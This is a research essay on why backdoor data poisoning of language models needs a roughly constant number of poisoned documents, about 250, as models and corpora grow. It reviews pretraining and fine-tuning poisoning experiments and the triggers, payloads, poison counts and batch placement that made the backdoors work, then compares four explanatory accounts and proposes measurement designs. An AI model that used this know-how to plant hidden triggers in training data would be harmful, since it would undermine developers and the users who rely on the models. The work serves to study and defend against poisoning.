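# Experiments to explain why triggered data poisoning needs so few documents

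## Conditional poisoning and the result that needs explaining

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds material to a machine-learning system's training data so that the trained model behaves in a way its developer did not intend. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first known case dates from 2006 and targeted software that wrote signatures for computer worms. Later attacks targeted spam filters, image classifiers and language models.

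In conditional poisoning, the added data changes the model's behavior only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular string or pattern. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a developer can easily miss the change in ordinary testing.

In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 documents were enough to poison a language model in this way. The number barely changed as the models grew more than twentyfold and their training data grew with them. One would expect a larger corpus to dilute the effect of a few hundred documents, and nobody has yet settled why it did not.

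### How a model acquires a hidden behaviour

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Pretraining does this over an enormous amount of text, most of it from the public web, which produces a model that can continue almost any passage in the same manner. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set, such as questions paired with good answers, which turns it into an assistant.

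A poisoned document is one that somebody has added to the training data to plant a behaviour. In the harmless version that most experiments use, a passage of ordinary text breaks off and is followed by the trigger, then random tokens. The random tokens are the payload, which is the output the poisoned model produces in response to the trigger. The model learns from this document as it does from any other, by raising the probability of the tokens that came next. If it associates the trigger with gibberish strongly enough, it has a backdoor, so it produces gibberish when a prompt ends with the trigger and writes as before when the trigger is absent.

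Two measurements show whether a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test prompts on which the model produces the payload. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. The second is needed because a model that misbehaved on any odd string would also have a high attack success rate, even though it had not learned to respond to the specific trigger.

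The amount of poison in the data can be measured in two ways, and the puzzle depends on the difference between them. The poison count, k, is the number of poisoned documents. The poison fraction is poisoned data as a share of all training data. Adding clean data while k stays fixed lowers the fraction, which is called dilution.

### Hidden behaviour versus general damage

An attacker could instead try to make the model worse at everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning and distinguishes it from backdoors, which affect only a small set of inputs. Some of the simplest availability attacks may need a large percentage of poisoned samples, and the damage usually shows up in the performance figures developers already monitor.

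General damage does seem to follow the fraction. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of clean and poisoned models and compared how well each predicted clean text. With ε for the poison fraction, the relative loss of quality came out close to a power law,

Δ(ε) ≈ C · ε^a,

where C and a shift with the size of the model and the length of training. Their poisoned documents contained a trigger, followed by gibberish or by a switch of language, but the power law describes only what happened to text without one. Because they wanted to see overall degradation, they also used larger fractions than people who study backdoors.

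Gibberish with no trigger in front of it does little damage. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, mixed random tokens into the training data of models the size of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. When 5% of the data was noise, the models' prediction loss on clean text rose by 0.2%. At 20% noise, it rose by about 1%. The largest model in the 2025 backdoor experiment broke down completely after its trigger when poison made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, about one thirty-thousandth of the 5% noise share. The two outcomes are not on the same scale, because the first is an average over all clean text and the second is behaviour in a single rare situation that only the poison describes.

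Still, it was reasonable to think about backdoors in fractions too. Training minimizes an average over the corpus, which for a mixture is

L = (1 − ε) · L_clean + ε · L_poison,

so the poison pulls on the parameters with a weight of ε. Double the clean data and that weight halves. Reasoning of this sort suggests that an attacker who faces twenty times as much text needs about twenty times as many documents. Yiming Zhang and colleagues, whose 2024 study introduced the gibberish backdoor in pretraining, had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the corpus. For a model with 600 million parameters and a standard training set, that would come to about 7,000 documents of the length used in the 2025 experiment. For a model with 13 billion it would be about 155,000.

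### The pretraining experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while their share of the training data fell. They trained models with 600 million (600M), 2 billion (2B), 7 billion (7B) and 13 billion (13B) parameters from scratch. Each got a Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that a 2022 study found to make the best use of a computing budget. They also trained 600M and 2B models on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the corpus. They repeated each of these setups with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models, to show how much results varied by chance with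 the starting parameters or the order of the data.

The payload was gibberish because one can check for gibberish in a model that has only been pretrained. Many other planted behaviours become visible only after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning before every measurement would have taken far more compute.

Souly and colleagues measured gibberish by perplexity. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ ln p(token t | all tokens before it) ).

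The quantity inside the brackets is the average surprise per token, or cross-entropy. A perplexity of 20 means that the text is about as hard to predict as a string of choices among 20 equally likely tokens, so random text has a higher perplexity than fluent text. At regular points in training, Souly and colleagues had the model continue 300 clean passages with and without the trigger, and recorded the gap in perplexity between the two continuations of each passage. They counted a gap above 50 as success, a threshold they chose by looking at where the text visibly degrades.

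With 250 documents the gap exceeded 200 at the end of training for every model size. With 100 documents no model acquired the backdoor. The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, so 250 of them amount to 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set at 600M and 0.00016% at 13B. The same arithmetic gives the shares for all eight combinations:

| Model | Training tokens | Share of 100 documents (no backdoor) | Share of 250 documents (backdoor) |
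|---|---|---|---|
| 600M, half data | 6 billion | 0.0028% | 0.0070% |
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% |
| 600M, double data | 24 billion | 0.00070% | 0.0018% |
| 2B, half data | 20 billion | 0.00084% | 0.0021% |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.00042% | 0.0011% |
| 2B, double data | 80 billion | 0.00021% | 0.00053% |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.00012% | 0.00030% |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.000065% | 0.00016% |

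The fraction of poisoned tokens alone does not decide whether the backdoor appears, because no threshold in the table separates the successes from the failures. Even with model size fixed at 600M, 100 documents failed in the half-sized corpus, where they made up 0.0028% of the tokens, while 250 documents worked in the double-sized corpus, where they made up only 0.0018%.

In the charts that Anthropic published with its summary of the work, 20 to 25% of the way through training, the models with 500 poisoned documents begin to break down after the trigger. With 250 documents, the 2B, 7B and 13B models begin to do so between 45 and 60% of the way through. Because the poisoned documents were placed at random, both ranges mean that the model had trained on roughly 100 to 150 of them by then. Halving or doubling the clean data did not noticeably change that number for the 600M and 2B models.

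The number of poisoned documents needed is only near-constant across model sizes, though. With 250 documents, the 600M model starts to break down only at about 75% of training, after some 190 poisoned documents, and ends with a gap of about 240, while the 7B and 13B models reach 400 to 500. With 500 documents the difference disappears, and all four sizes finish between about 355 and 460. If anything, then, the smallest model needed more poison than the large ones, even though poison made up the largest share of its training data. The 7B and 13B models also seem to have come close to breaking down with 100 documents, since in runs with more poison their gaps start to climb after about 100 to 125.

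In the 600M curves, the text after the trigger already has a perplexity of 200 to 350 very early in training, before the model has trained on more than a few poisoned documents. Perplexity then drops to between 50 and 100 and stays there until the lasting rise. The early peak may not be due to the poisoning. Perhaps any unfamiliar string raises perplexity when a model has barely begun to learn. Prompts with a different string in place of the trigger would have tested this, but the main runs compare only prompts with the trigger and prompts without it. They would be worth adding if the experiment is repeated.

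### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then asked whether the number of poisoned examples also determines the success of poisoning during fine-tuning, where datasets are small enough that their size can be varied over a much wider range. They used Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which outsiders could fine-tune only through the company's public interface.

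In one GPT-3.5-turbo experiment, the payload was a switch of language. The clean examples were English questions with English answers, while the poisoned examples had the trigger in the question and a German answer. The experiment used datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and for each size the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest. The evidence is weaker for the largest dataset because cost limited most settings to a single run. Still, if the number of poisoned examples needed had grown anywhere near in proportion to the clean data, the results would have shown it clearly.

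With Llama the payload was compliance with requests that the model otherwise refuses, and the range of clean data was again 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues report the median of five runs per setting. The poison count again decided success, and the models kept behaving normally both without the trigger and with a similar but wrong one. An automated search for a simple formula gave

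attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k),

with n for the size of the dataset and k for the number of poisoned examples. As k grows, 0.86^k shrinks towards zero, and the dependence on n goes with it. Set the success rate to some target s, solve for k, and the required count k* (the smallest count at which the backdoor works by that criterion) becomes

k* = [ln ln n − ln ln(0.86/s)] / ln(1/0.86).

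The formula depends on the dataset size n only through the logarithm of its logarithm. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed by ln(5/3)/0.151, or about 3.4, whatever the target. Souly and colleagues warn that a different choice of permitted operations could have produced a different formula, so its exact shape deserves little trust, and the main result to take from it is the weak dependence on n.

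Other factors changed the number of poisoned examples needed considerably. One was the learning rate, which sets how far each training step shifts the parameters. Lowering it for GPT-3.5-turbo from 16 times a base value to the base value itself raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Counts such as 250 or 50 therefore apply to a particular training recipe, and the finding is only that the count stays the same when clean data is added to that recipe.

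Clean data can sometimes weaken a backdoor. When all the poisoned examples came first and only clean fine-tuning followed, Llama's attack success rate fell almost to zero by 100,000 clean examples. In the opposite order, more clean fine-tuning beforehand made the backdoor harder to plant, and Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this. The content of the clean data also matters. They took GPT-3.5-turbo models that already had the language-switch backdoor and trained them further on German questions with English answers. About a hundred such examples brought the attack success rate below 30%, whereas tens of thousands of unrelated examples had almost no effect in the main fine-tuning runs. The comparison is loose because the German examples came after the poison instead of being mixed in with it, but it suggests that clean data weakens a backdoor more when it directly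 contradicts the payload.

The Llama datasets also contained, for every poisoned example, one request of the same kind without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The rest of the clean data was ordinary instruction-following. When the dataset grew a hundredfold with the number of poisoned examples fixed, the number of clean examples resembling the poison therefore stayed fixed too. These runs don't show whether the number of poisoned examples needed would have stayed the same if the number of similar clean examples had also increased a hundredfold.

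### What the experiments leave open

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed stays roughly constant as models grow, but they did not set out to test why, and their design makes the cause hard to identify. In the main comparison, model size and dataset size increase together, and the two changes might have opposite effects. More clean data could weaken the poison, while a larger model could learn more from each poisoned document, since Souly and colleagues note that larger models need fewer examples to learn from. The number could stay constant because neither effect exists, or because the two cancel when data and model size grow in the Chinchilla proportion.

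The half and double runs partly address this worry because they vary data at a fixed model size, but they span only a factor of four and cover only the two smallest models. No runs vary size at exactly fixed data, but two happen to come close. The 600M model on double data trained on 24 billion tokens, and the 2B model on half data trained on 20 billion. The 2B model broke down after somewhat fewer poisoned documents, which fits the idea that size helps the backdoor, but one pair of models is weak evidence.

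The three poison counts are also far apart, so the final results show only that the required count lies between 100 and 250 in every combination. If the required count grew with the fourth root of the data, it would rise by a factor of about 2.2 between 12 billion and 260 billion tokens, which could fit within that range. The training curves make this unlikely because the larger models broke down earlier, but model size and data rise together in those curves too.

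The payload may also matter. Producing gibberish takes no skill, since the model only has to stop writing fluent text. Switching language takes more, but the GPT-3.5-turbo runs and a further set on Pythia, an open family of models, showed the same dependence on the number of poisoned documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a far more demanding behaviour and found that 250 documents had no effect after clean post-training at any of three model sizes, with one run per setting. The harder payload, the extra training or both could explain this result. The figure of 250 therefore applies to simple payloads in models that have had no further training after pretraining.

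It is less surprising than it sounds that a handful of examples can plant a rule. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* that a single sample can do it in linear models and small two-layer networks. It is harder to explain why the number needed stays nearly flat as the clean data grows, and there are four competing accounts. The memorization account is that the model stores the individual poisoned documents, much as it stores other texts that appear often enough in its training data. The shortcut-feature account is that the model learns the trigger quickly because it is a simple and reliable sign of what comes next. The spare-capacity account is that a large network has room for an extra rule on top of everything the clean data requires. The low-interference account is that clean text so rarely involves the trigger that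 adding more of it does little to counteract the poison.

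## The four explanations and where their predictions differ

Any of the four explanations could account for why 250 documents were enough, so the result alone doesn't favour one of them. They differ in what they predict will raise or lower the required count k*. Most of the ideas behind them predate the pretraining experiment. They come largely from work on classifiers, especially image classifiers, so they need some adapting to apply to a language model.

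### Memorization

If the model has stored the poisoned documents, the trigger presumably brings back something like them. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that neural networks fit even the mislabelled examples in their training data because most data has a long tail of small groups, such as birds of one species photographed from one odd angle. Many of these groups contribute a single example to the training set. A learner can't tell whether a lone example represents a group that will appear again or is a mistake, so it does best to store both. In one worked case with 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only ones of their kind, and a learner that fails to fit them is about 7 percentage points less accurate than it could be.

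Feldman also gave memorization a definition that one can measure. For training example i,

mem(i) = P(correct on i | trained with i) − P(correct on i | trained without i).

A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because it trained on that example. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated this value for the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 2,000 models on random 70% subsets and compared those that had trained on a given image with those that had not. About 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing those images lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6. They also found 1,462 test images that depended strongly on particular memorized training images, and 1,298 of these depended on just one. *An Empirical Study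 of Memorization in NLP* (2022) applied the theory to language tasks, using an approximation instead of retraining so many models.

By Feldman's definition, though, a backdoor made from 250 documents is hardly memorized. If one document were removed, the model would almost certainly still produce gibberish after the trigger, so each document's memorization score is close to zero. Feldman notes that when an example has many similar neighbours in the data, a learner can infer its label from them without memorizing it. The model would have to memorize only the exact gibberish in each document, because Souly and colleagues drew fresh random tokens every time, and knowing one document's tokens doesn't help predict another's.

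A backdoor that works on new prompts does not rule out memorization. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a network can combine what it has memorized about rare examples with other features, so stored examples may be useful in new settings. If memorization is the explanation, however, the model's behavior should show traces of the individual documents. The backdoor should work better after openings that appeared in the poisoned documents than after new ones, and the output should sometimes contain pieces of the gibberish from training. Copies of one document should also work at least as well as the same number of different documents. If none of these predictions holds, calling the effect "memorization" probably adds nothing to the explanation.

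### Shortcut features

The shortcut-feature account treats the trigger as a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests and fails when conditions change. In the paper's toy example, a network must tell stars from moons. The training stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are always in the other two corners, so the network learns the positions and ignores the shapes.

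Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from overfitting. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but not on new examples drawn in the same way, whereas a shortcut works on both. By that standard the gibberish backdoor looks like a shortcut, since it worked on passages that Souly and colleagues had held out of training. Geirhos and colleagues also note that shortcuts persist when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. The poisoning also kept working as the dataset grew, but for a different reason. A larger photo collection has more cows on grass, so the share of misleading examples stays about the same, while in the poisoning experiment the share fell more than twentyfold.

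A distinction between two properties of a feature is more useful for designing experiments. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call them predictivity, or how often the feature gives the right answer, and availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They built artificial datasets in which every input carried two features and varied these properties separately. In one setting the main feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. The networks relied on the shortcut more than an optimal classifier would. This bias grew with network depth and was largely absent from linear models.

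For a backdoor, predictivity is trigger reliability, the share of trigger occurrences in the training data that are followed by the payload. An odd string that appears only in the poisoned documents is 100% reliable, and probably highly available too. But the two properties may be hard to vary separately, because making a trigger less reliable may also make it less available. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that availability, by a different measure, rises with the correlation between the shortcut and the correct label.

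In Hermann and colleagues' data, both features are present in every example, whereas a trigger is absent from nearly all training examples. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) also concerns features that compete across a whole dataset, and finds that networks rely only on the simplest feature when every feature predicts the label perfectly. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) studies a case closer to a backdoor. In its experiments, simple features guided predictions only for the subgroups that had been trained with them, so the network behaved like a decision tree with several levels. A backdoored model has much the same structure, with one branch for text containing the trigger and another for all other text.

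None of this yet says why the size of the clean corpus shouldn't matter. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to get there. They treat learning as compression, in which a rule has a fixed cost in bits for describing it and a further cost for each example it predicts imperfectly. For N examples the part of the bill that depends on the rule is

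cost = C + N · D,

where C is the length of the rule's description and D the average number of excess bits per example. A complicated but accurate rule wins only when there is enough data to repay its larger C. Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits, and the features their networks relied on changed with the amount of data in the way the theory predicts.

One can extend the argument to a backdoor, which they did not test. A rule about the trigger costs C bits to describe and saves s bits on each poisoned document, so it pays for itself once

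k > C / s.

The size of the clean corpus does not appear, because the rule makes no difference on documents without the trigger. The saving s is probably smaller than the length of the gibberish suggests. After a few random tokens, the model can predict more gibberish from the text alone, so the trigger helps mainly with those first few. On this account, k* should rise when the trigger becomes less reliable or harder to pick out, and should not change when clean text without the trigger is added.

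### Spare capacity

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines spare room precisely for classifiers with two classes. Its "memorization capacity" is the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which a type of classifier can assign any labels while still being right on ordinary data with probability 1. This measures what the classifier could hold in addition to its real task, unlike Feldman's similarly named measure, which concerns a single training example.

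Suppose a linear classifier's inputs have 1,000 dimensions, but the clean data varies along only 50 of them. The weights on the other 950 don't affect its predictions on clean data, so a backdoor can use them. Manoj and Blum proved that, in their setting, a backdoor is possible exactly when there is some spare capacity of this kind for the triggers available to the attacker.

That describes which functions a model can represent, but not how many examples training needs to find one. Manoj and Blum's theorems do give a sufficient number of poisoned examples, which grows with the complexity of the model class, but the number required may be far smaller. They also assume that some classifier in the class makes no errors on clean data. A language model never predicts text perfectly, and a larger one would usually do better, so it isn't obvious that a language model has any unused capacity.

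The capacity explanation makes a prediction about k* only if we also assume that a rule is harder to learn when it has to displace something the network uses to fit the clean data. That version can be tested, because k* should rise when a network is made so small that it clearly has no spare capacity. If such a network learns the backdoor from as few documents as one with capacity to spare, capacity may still be a precondition, but it doesn't explain why k* is low.

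### Low interference

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) gives a statistical version of the idea that clean data hardly counteracts the poison. The paper represents each input as a point in space and the trigger as a fixed shift applied to that point. It shows that a shift of a given size works best in the direction in which the clean data varies least. If the clean data follows a bell curve in every direction, the size of the shift has to grow roughly with the square root of ln n, where n is the number of training examples. If the clean data does not vary at all in some direction, any shift in that direction works, however small.

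Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the trigger's direction in a small simulation. They drew 100 points from two side-by-side classes, with more spread horizontally than vertically, and poisoned 20% of them. The poisoned model made the fewest errors on triggered inputs when the trigger shifted them vertically, at right angles to the line joining the classes. Few clean points lay in that direction, so few conflicted with the poisoned points.

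In text, the closest thing to a direction without variation is a string that never occurs in the clean data. Peinemann and colleagues describe earlier work that makes a similar argument, that the training updates for the backdoor are nearly at right angles to those for the clean task.

Wang and colleagues' theory does not explain the pretraining result, though. Their guarantees assume that the poison fraction, ρ, stays above some fixed level as the data grows, and their upper bound on errors with the trigger contains the factor 1/ρ. If the corpus keeps growing while the number of poisoned documents stays at 250, ρ goes to zero and the bound becomes useless. Wang and colleagues explicitly leave this case open. The low-interference account uses their idea that the overlap between clean data and trigger matters. It predicts that k* should rise when clean text that contains or resembles the trigger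 continues normally.

### A one-weight model

A toy calculation shows how low interference can make an attack's success depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their fraction of the training data. It is only an illustration, since a language model has billions of weights and does not minimize squared error.

Suppose that a single weight w determines how strongly the model produces the payload after the trigger. There are k poisoned examples, for which the right value is r. There are also m counterexamples, which contain the trigger but continue normally, so that for them the right value is 0. Finally there is a penalty of fixed size L on large weights. Training then minimizes

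k(w − r)² + m·w² + L·w².

Set the derivative to zero and the best weight is

w = rk / (k + m + L).

Say that the backdoor works when w is above r/2. That happens when k is greater than m + L, so

k* = m + L.

Clean documents without the trigger don't involve this weight, so their number doesn't affect it.

Real triggers may also occur naturally. If a share q of the n clean documents contains the trigger, then m = qn and

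k* = qn + L.

With L = 200 and q equal to one in a million, this gives:

| Clean documents (n) | Natural counterexamples (qn) | Required count (k*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 210 |
| 100 million | 100 | 300 |
| 200 million | 200 | 400 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 10,200 |

The required count is nearly flat until n approaches L/q, here 200 million documents, and then grows in proportion to the data. Someone would therefore conclude that the required count is constant if they tested only the small corpora, or that the required fraction is constant if they tested only the largest.

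The pretraining experiment probably lay on the flat part. The required count stayed between 100 and 250 as the corpora grew from 6 million to 260 million documents, assuming roughly 1,000 tokens per document. If the toy model held and nothing else changed, q would have to be below about six in ten million. An unusual string can easily be rarer than that, but a trigger made of ordinary words might not be, and its required count could start to climb well within the range of existing corpora.

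The other accounts can be fitted into the same equation to some extent. Let the trigger enter the model with a signal of strength a, much as Hermann and colleagues amplify their features. The required count becomes

k* = m + L/a².

A trigger with twice the signal needs a quarter as many documents to overcome the penalty. Spare capacity could affect the number of documents through L, if adding a rule to a fuller network carries a larger penalty.

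To represent memorization, give each document a private weight of its own next to the shared weight for the trigger, with the same penalty on each. Suppose there are no counterexamples and the k poisoned documents are all different. The shared weight then ends up k times as large as each private one, because every document pushes on it. If all k documents are copies of a single text, the two weights grow equally. Training has no means of telling whether the trigger or the rest of the text is responsible, and the weight for the trigger never gets past r/2, however many copies there are. With c different texts, each copied equally often,

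k* = L · c / (c − 1).

For L = 200, this is 400 documents with two texts and about 222 with ten. Most of the advantage of variety comes from the first few texts, so an experiment comparing 50 different texts with 250 would probably detect no difference, while one comparing a single text with 250 might detect a large one.

The weak point of the model is the penalty. L is a fixed number set against a sum over examples, and that choice is what makes k* independent of n when m is zero. Peinemann and colleagues make the same choice in their proof for linear classifiers. But suppose that training minimizes the average loss over the n documents plus a fixed penalty λ·w². Multiply through by n and the penalty becomes λn, so

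k* = m + λn.

With λ = 0.00002, k* rises from 200 at 10 million documents to 20,000 at 1 billion, even if no clean document contains the trigger, so the attacker again needs to poison a constant fraction of the documents.

It isn't clear which version is closer to real training. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A larger corpus at the same batch size means more steps between poisoned documents, so the total shrinkage should grow with n. The near-constant count suggests that this effect was small in the pretraining experiment, or that something else compensated for it. A flat k* is therefore evidence about both the optimizer and the clean data, and repeating a run with different weight decay would help separate their effects.

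The toy model also leaves out when poisoned samples appear during training. In runs on a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, Souly and colleagues varied the density of poisoned samples in the training batches. When poison made up half of a batch, the model needed more poisoned samples in total than when it made up a tenth. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and a dense batch uses many samples in one update. None of the four explanations obviously predicts this effect. An experiment that varies k should therefore keep the number of poisoned samples per batch low and similar across runs.

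### What each account predicts

The table shows which way k* should move under each explanation taken alone. Added clean data has two rows because filtered text only dilutes the poisoned documents, while a larger sample of the web also adds natural uses of the trigger.

| Change | Memorization | Shortcut feature | Spare capacity | Low interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider model, same data | Falls | About flat | Falls until there is room, then flat | About flat |
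| More data of the usual mixture, same model | Rises | Flat, then rises as natural uses make the trigger less reliable | Flat, then rises as the model fills up | Flat, then rises with natural uses of the trigger |
| Dilution with text free of the trigger | Rises | Flat | Flat, then rises as the model fills up | Flat |
| Lower trigger reliability (more counterexamples) | Flat or a slight rise | Rises | About flat | Rises |
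| More clean text close to the trigger, but without it | About flat | Flat or a slight rise | About flat | Rises |
| Copies of one document in place of distinct ones | Flat or falls | Rises | About flat | About flat |

Some of these predictions are more certain than others. Those in the memorization column depend on the assumptions that larger models store more text and that further training gradually overwrites it. The shortcut prediction for width is a guess, since Hermann and colleagues' clearest result is about depth. "About flat" often means only that the explanation gives no reason to expect a change.

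In the main pretraining comparison, where models and corpus grew together, all four explanations can predict that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. Under memorization, a larger model's extra storage could offset the extra overwriting from a larger corpus. Under the other three, the shortcut stays just as reliable, a model that grows with its data may keep the same spare capacity, and an odd trigger stays rare. Repeating the comparison at 30 or 70 billion parameters would help assess risk but do little to separate the explanations.

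Other tests can't separate particular pairs of explanations. Widening the model at fixed data can't separate memorization from spare capacity, because both predict that k* falls. Adding trigger-free text can't separate the shortcut account from low interference, because both predict no change. Adding counterexamples can't separate that pair either. Each counterexample makes the trigger less reliable and also counteracts the poison, and the one-weight model represents both effects with the same term, m, so a rise in k* would fit either account.

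Adding clean text with near-triggers is a more promising test. Suppose the trigger is a made-up word, and the added documents contain similar made-up words followed by normal prose. The exact trigger is still 100% reliable, so the shortcut account predicts little change, while low interference predicts a clear rise. The test is imperfect because the model now has to tell the trigger from its lookalikes, which makes the trigger a less simple feature. A steep rise would still be hard to explain with the shortcut account.

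The last row best separates memorization from shortcuts, because their predictions there tend to point in opposite directions. That test needs new prompts, because a model that had memorized the whole copied document would also produce the payload if prompted with the document's opening, and the two explanations would then predict the same result.

The best way to test spare capacity is to vary both the model's width and the amount of clean data. Spare capacity predicts that adding clean data raises k* in a narrow model but not in a wide one, while low interference predicts the same effect at either width. Memorization might also predict a smaller rise in the wide model, so the test needs a comparison with text that the model has been shown to have stored.

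### How the accounts can be true together

More than one of these explanations could be true, because they explain partly different things. Capacity may be necessary for a backdoor to form at all. The simplicity of the trigger may explain why the model learns the backdoor so fast, and low interference may explain why the backdoor lasts to the end of training.

Souly and colleagues' Pythia runs show that how quickly a model learns a backdoor and how long the backdoor lasts can vary separately. They took checkpoints after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 training batches and trained each on batches containing only poison, with a switch from English to German as the payload. At the same learning rate, all three had a strong backdoor after four such batches, although the last checkpoint had trained on about four times as much clean text as the first. When clean pretraining resumed on the last checkpoint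 after five poisoned batches, the attack success rate declined slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. In other runs, backdoors that had all reached a success rate near 100% faded at different speeds, depending on how the poison had been spread over the batches. A batch held 1,024 sequences, so these runs used far more poison than 250 documents.

The required count k*, measured once at the end of training, reflects both how quickly the model learns the trigger and how much it later forgets. A trigger that the model learns slowly and keeps could have the same k* as one that it learns quickly and partly forgets. Recording the attack success rate throughout training would distinguish these cases with little extra compute.

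Even if low interference is right, it can explain only why the required count stays flat as clean data is added, not why the count is near 200 instead of 20 or 2,000. In the one-weight model with no counterexamples, k* is L/a², which depends on the penalty and on how strongly the trigger registers.

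## Measuring the number of poisoned documents a model needs

Most of the predictions that distinguish the four explanations are about whether the required number of poisoned documents, k*, rises, falls or stays the same when something else changes. A crude measurement can easily make k* look constant, because it hides small changes.

Every test uses the same basic procedure. Before training any models, experimenters choose a harmless payload whose effect can be observed in a pretrained model, set aside test prompts, and fix a success criterion. They then train models at several poison counts, with several random seeds at each count, plus a matching model without poison. To learn how the number of poisoned documents needed (k*) depends on the amount of clean data, they repeat the procedure at several corpus sizes.

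### The payload, the test prompts and the clean twin

The payload should be something that a pretrained model can do but normally wouldn't. Souly and colleagues rejected compliance with harmful requests as the payload for their pretraining runs because a model that has only learned to continue text will often continue those requests too. Hu and colleagues used a fixed terminal command, and their attack success rate stayed low after pretraining because the model didn't yet know the chat format of the test prompts. The rate rose once fine-tuning had taught the format, so with a payload like this, k* depends on the fine-tuning as well as on the poison.

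Gibberish and a switch of language avoid both problems. Souly and colleagues add that a language switch is easy to score and that the score depends little on how capable the model is. This helps when comparing model sizes, since a large model might need fewer examples of a difficult payload because it is better at the task. A very small model may not be able to write German, though, which is worth checking first.

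The test prompts should come from text that appears in no poisoned document, so that memorization isn't mistaken for learning a general rule. Hu and colleagues drew their test prompts from different topics and styles than the poison. For a trigger made up of file paths containing a certain name, they also compared new paths with paths from the poisoned documents. After fine-tuning, their largest model had an attack success rate of 92.0% on the new paths and 92.2% on the old ones. A large gap would have meant that success depended on resemblance to the training examples.

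The clean twin is a model with the same architecture, seed and data order but no poison. Running it on triggered prompts shows the trigger's effect without poisoning. This would show, for instance, whether poisoning contributed to the early perplexity peak in the 600M pretraining runs. *Poisoning the Genome* (Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) made this comparison for models trained on DNA sequences. The clean and poisoned models had almost the same perplexity on prompts without the trigger. After the trigger, the smaller of the two architectures had a perplexity of 3.1 to 3.4 when clean and about 1.01 when poisoned. Training a twin takes as much compute as training a poisoned model, but one twin can be used for every poison count at a given model and corpus size.

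### Choosing the outcome measure

The rise in perplexity is a suitable measure when the payload is gibberish, but not for other payloads. In the DNA models, the payload was a fixed sequence, so a working backdoor lowered perplexity. The size of the rise is also hard to interpret, because perplexity grows exponentially with surprise. If normal text has a perplexity of 20, a rise of 50 in perplexity means that surprise has increased by ln(70/20), or 1.25, while a rise of 200 means an increase of 2.40, which is less than twice as much. An average rise of 50 could also come from mild damage on every prompt or from a rise of 400 on one prompt in eight, so researchers should report the spread across prompts as well as the average.

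The attack success rate is easier to interpret and works for any payload one can score as present or absent. With 300 test prompts, its standard error is at most about 3 percentage points. Differences between training runs are usually much larger, so more prompts add little precision.

The log-probability of the payload needs no sampled text. For a prompt x, a trigger t and a payload y, one computes

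S = ln p(y | x, t) − ln p(y | x),

and subtracts the same quantity for the clean twin. For a language switch, y could be a German continuation of the prompt. It is best to use only the first few tokens of y, since after that the model can tell from the text itself that it should go on in German. This measure can pick up learning long before the payload appears in any output. By the same token, a large change in it may have no practical effect. If the payload's probability goes from one in a billion to one in 100,000, S rises by 9.2 and the model still almost never produces it.

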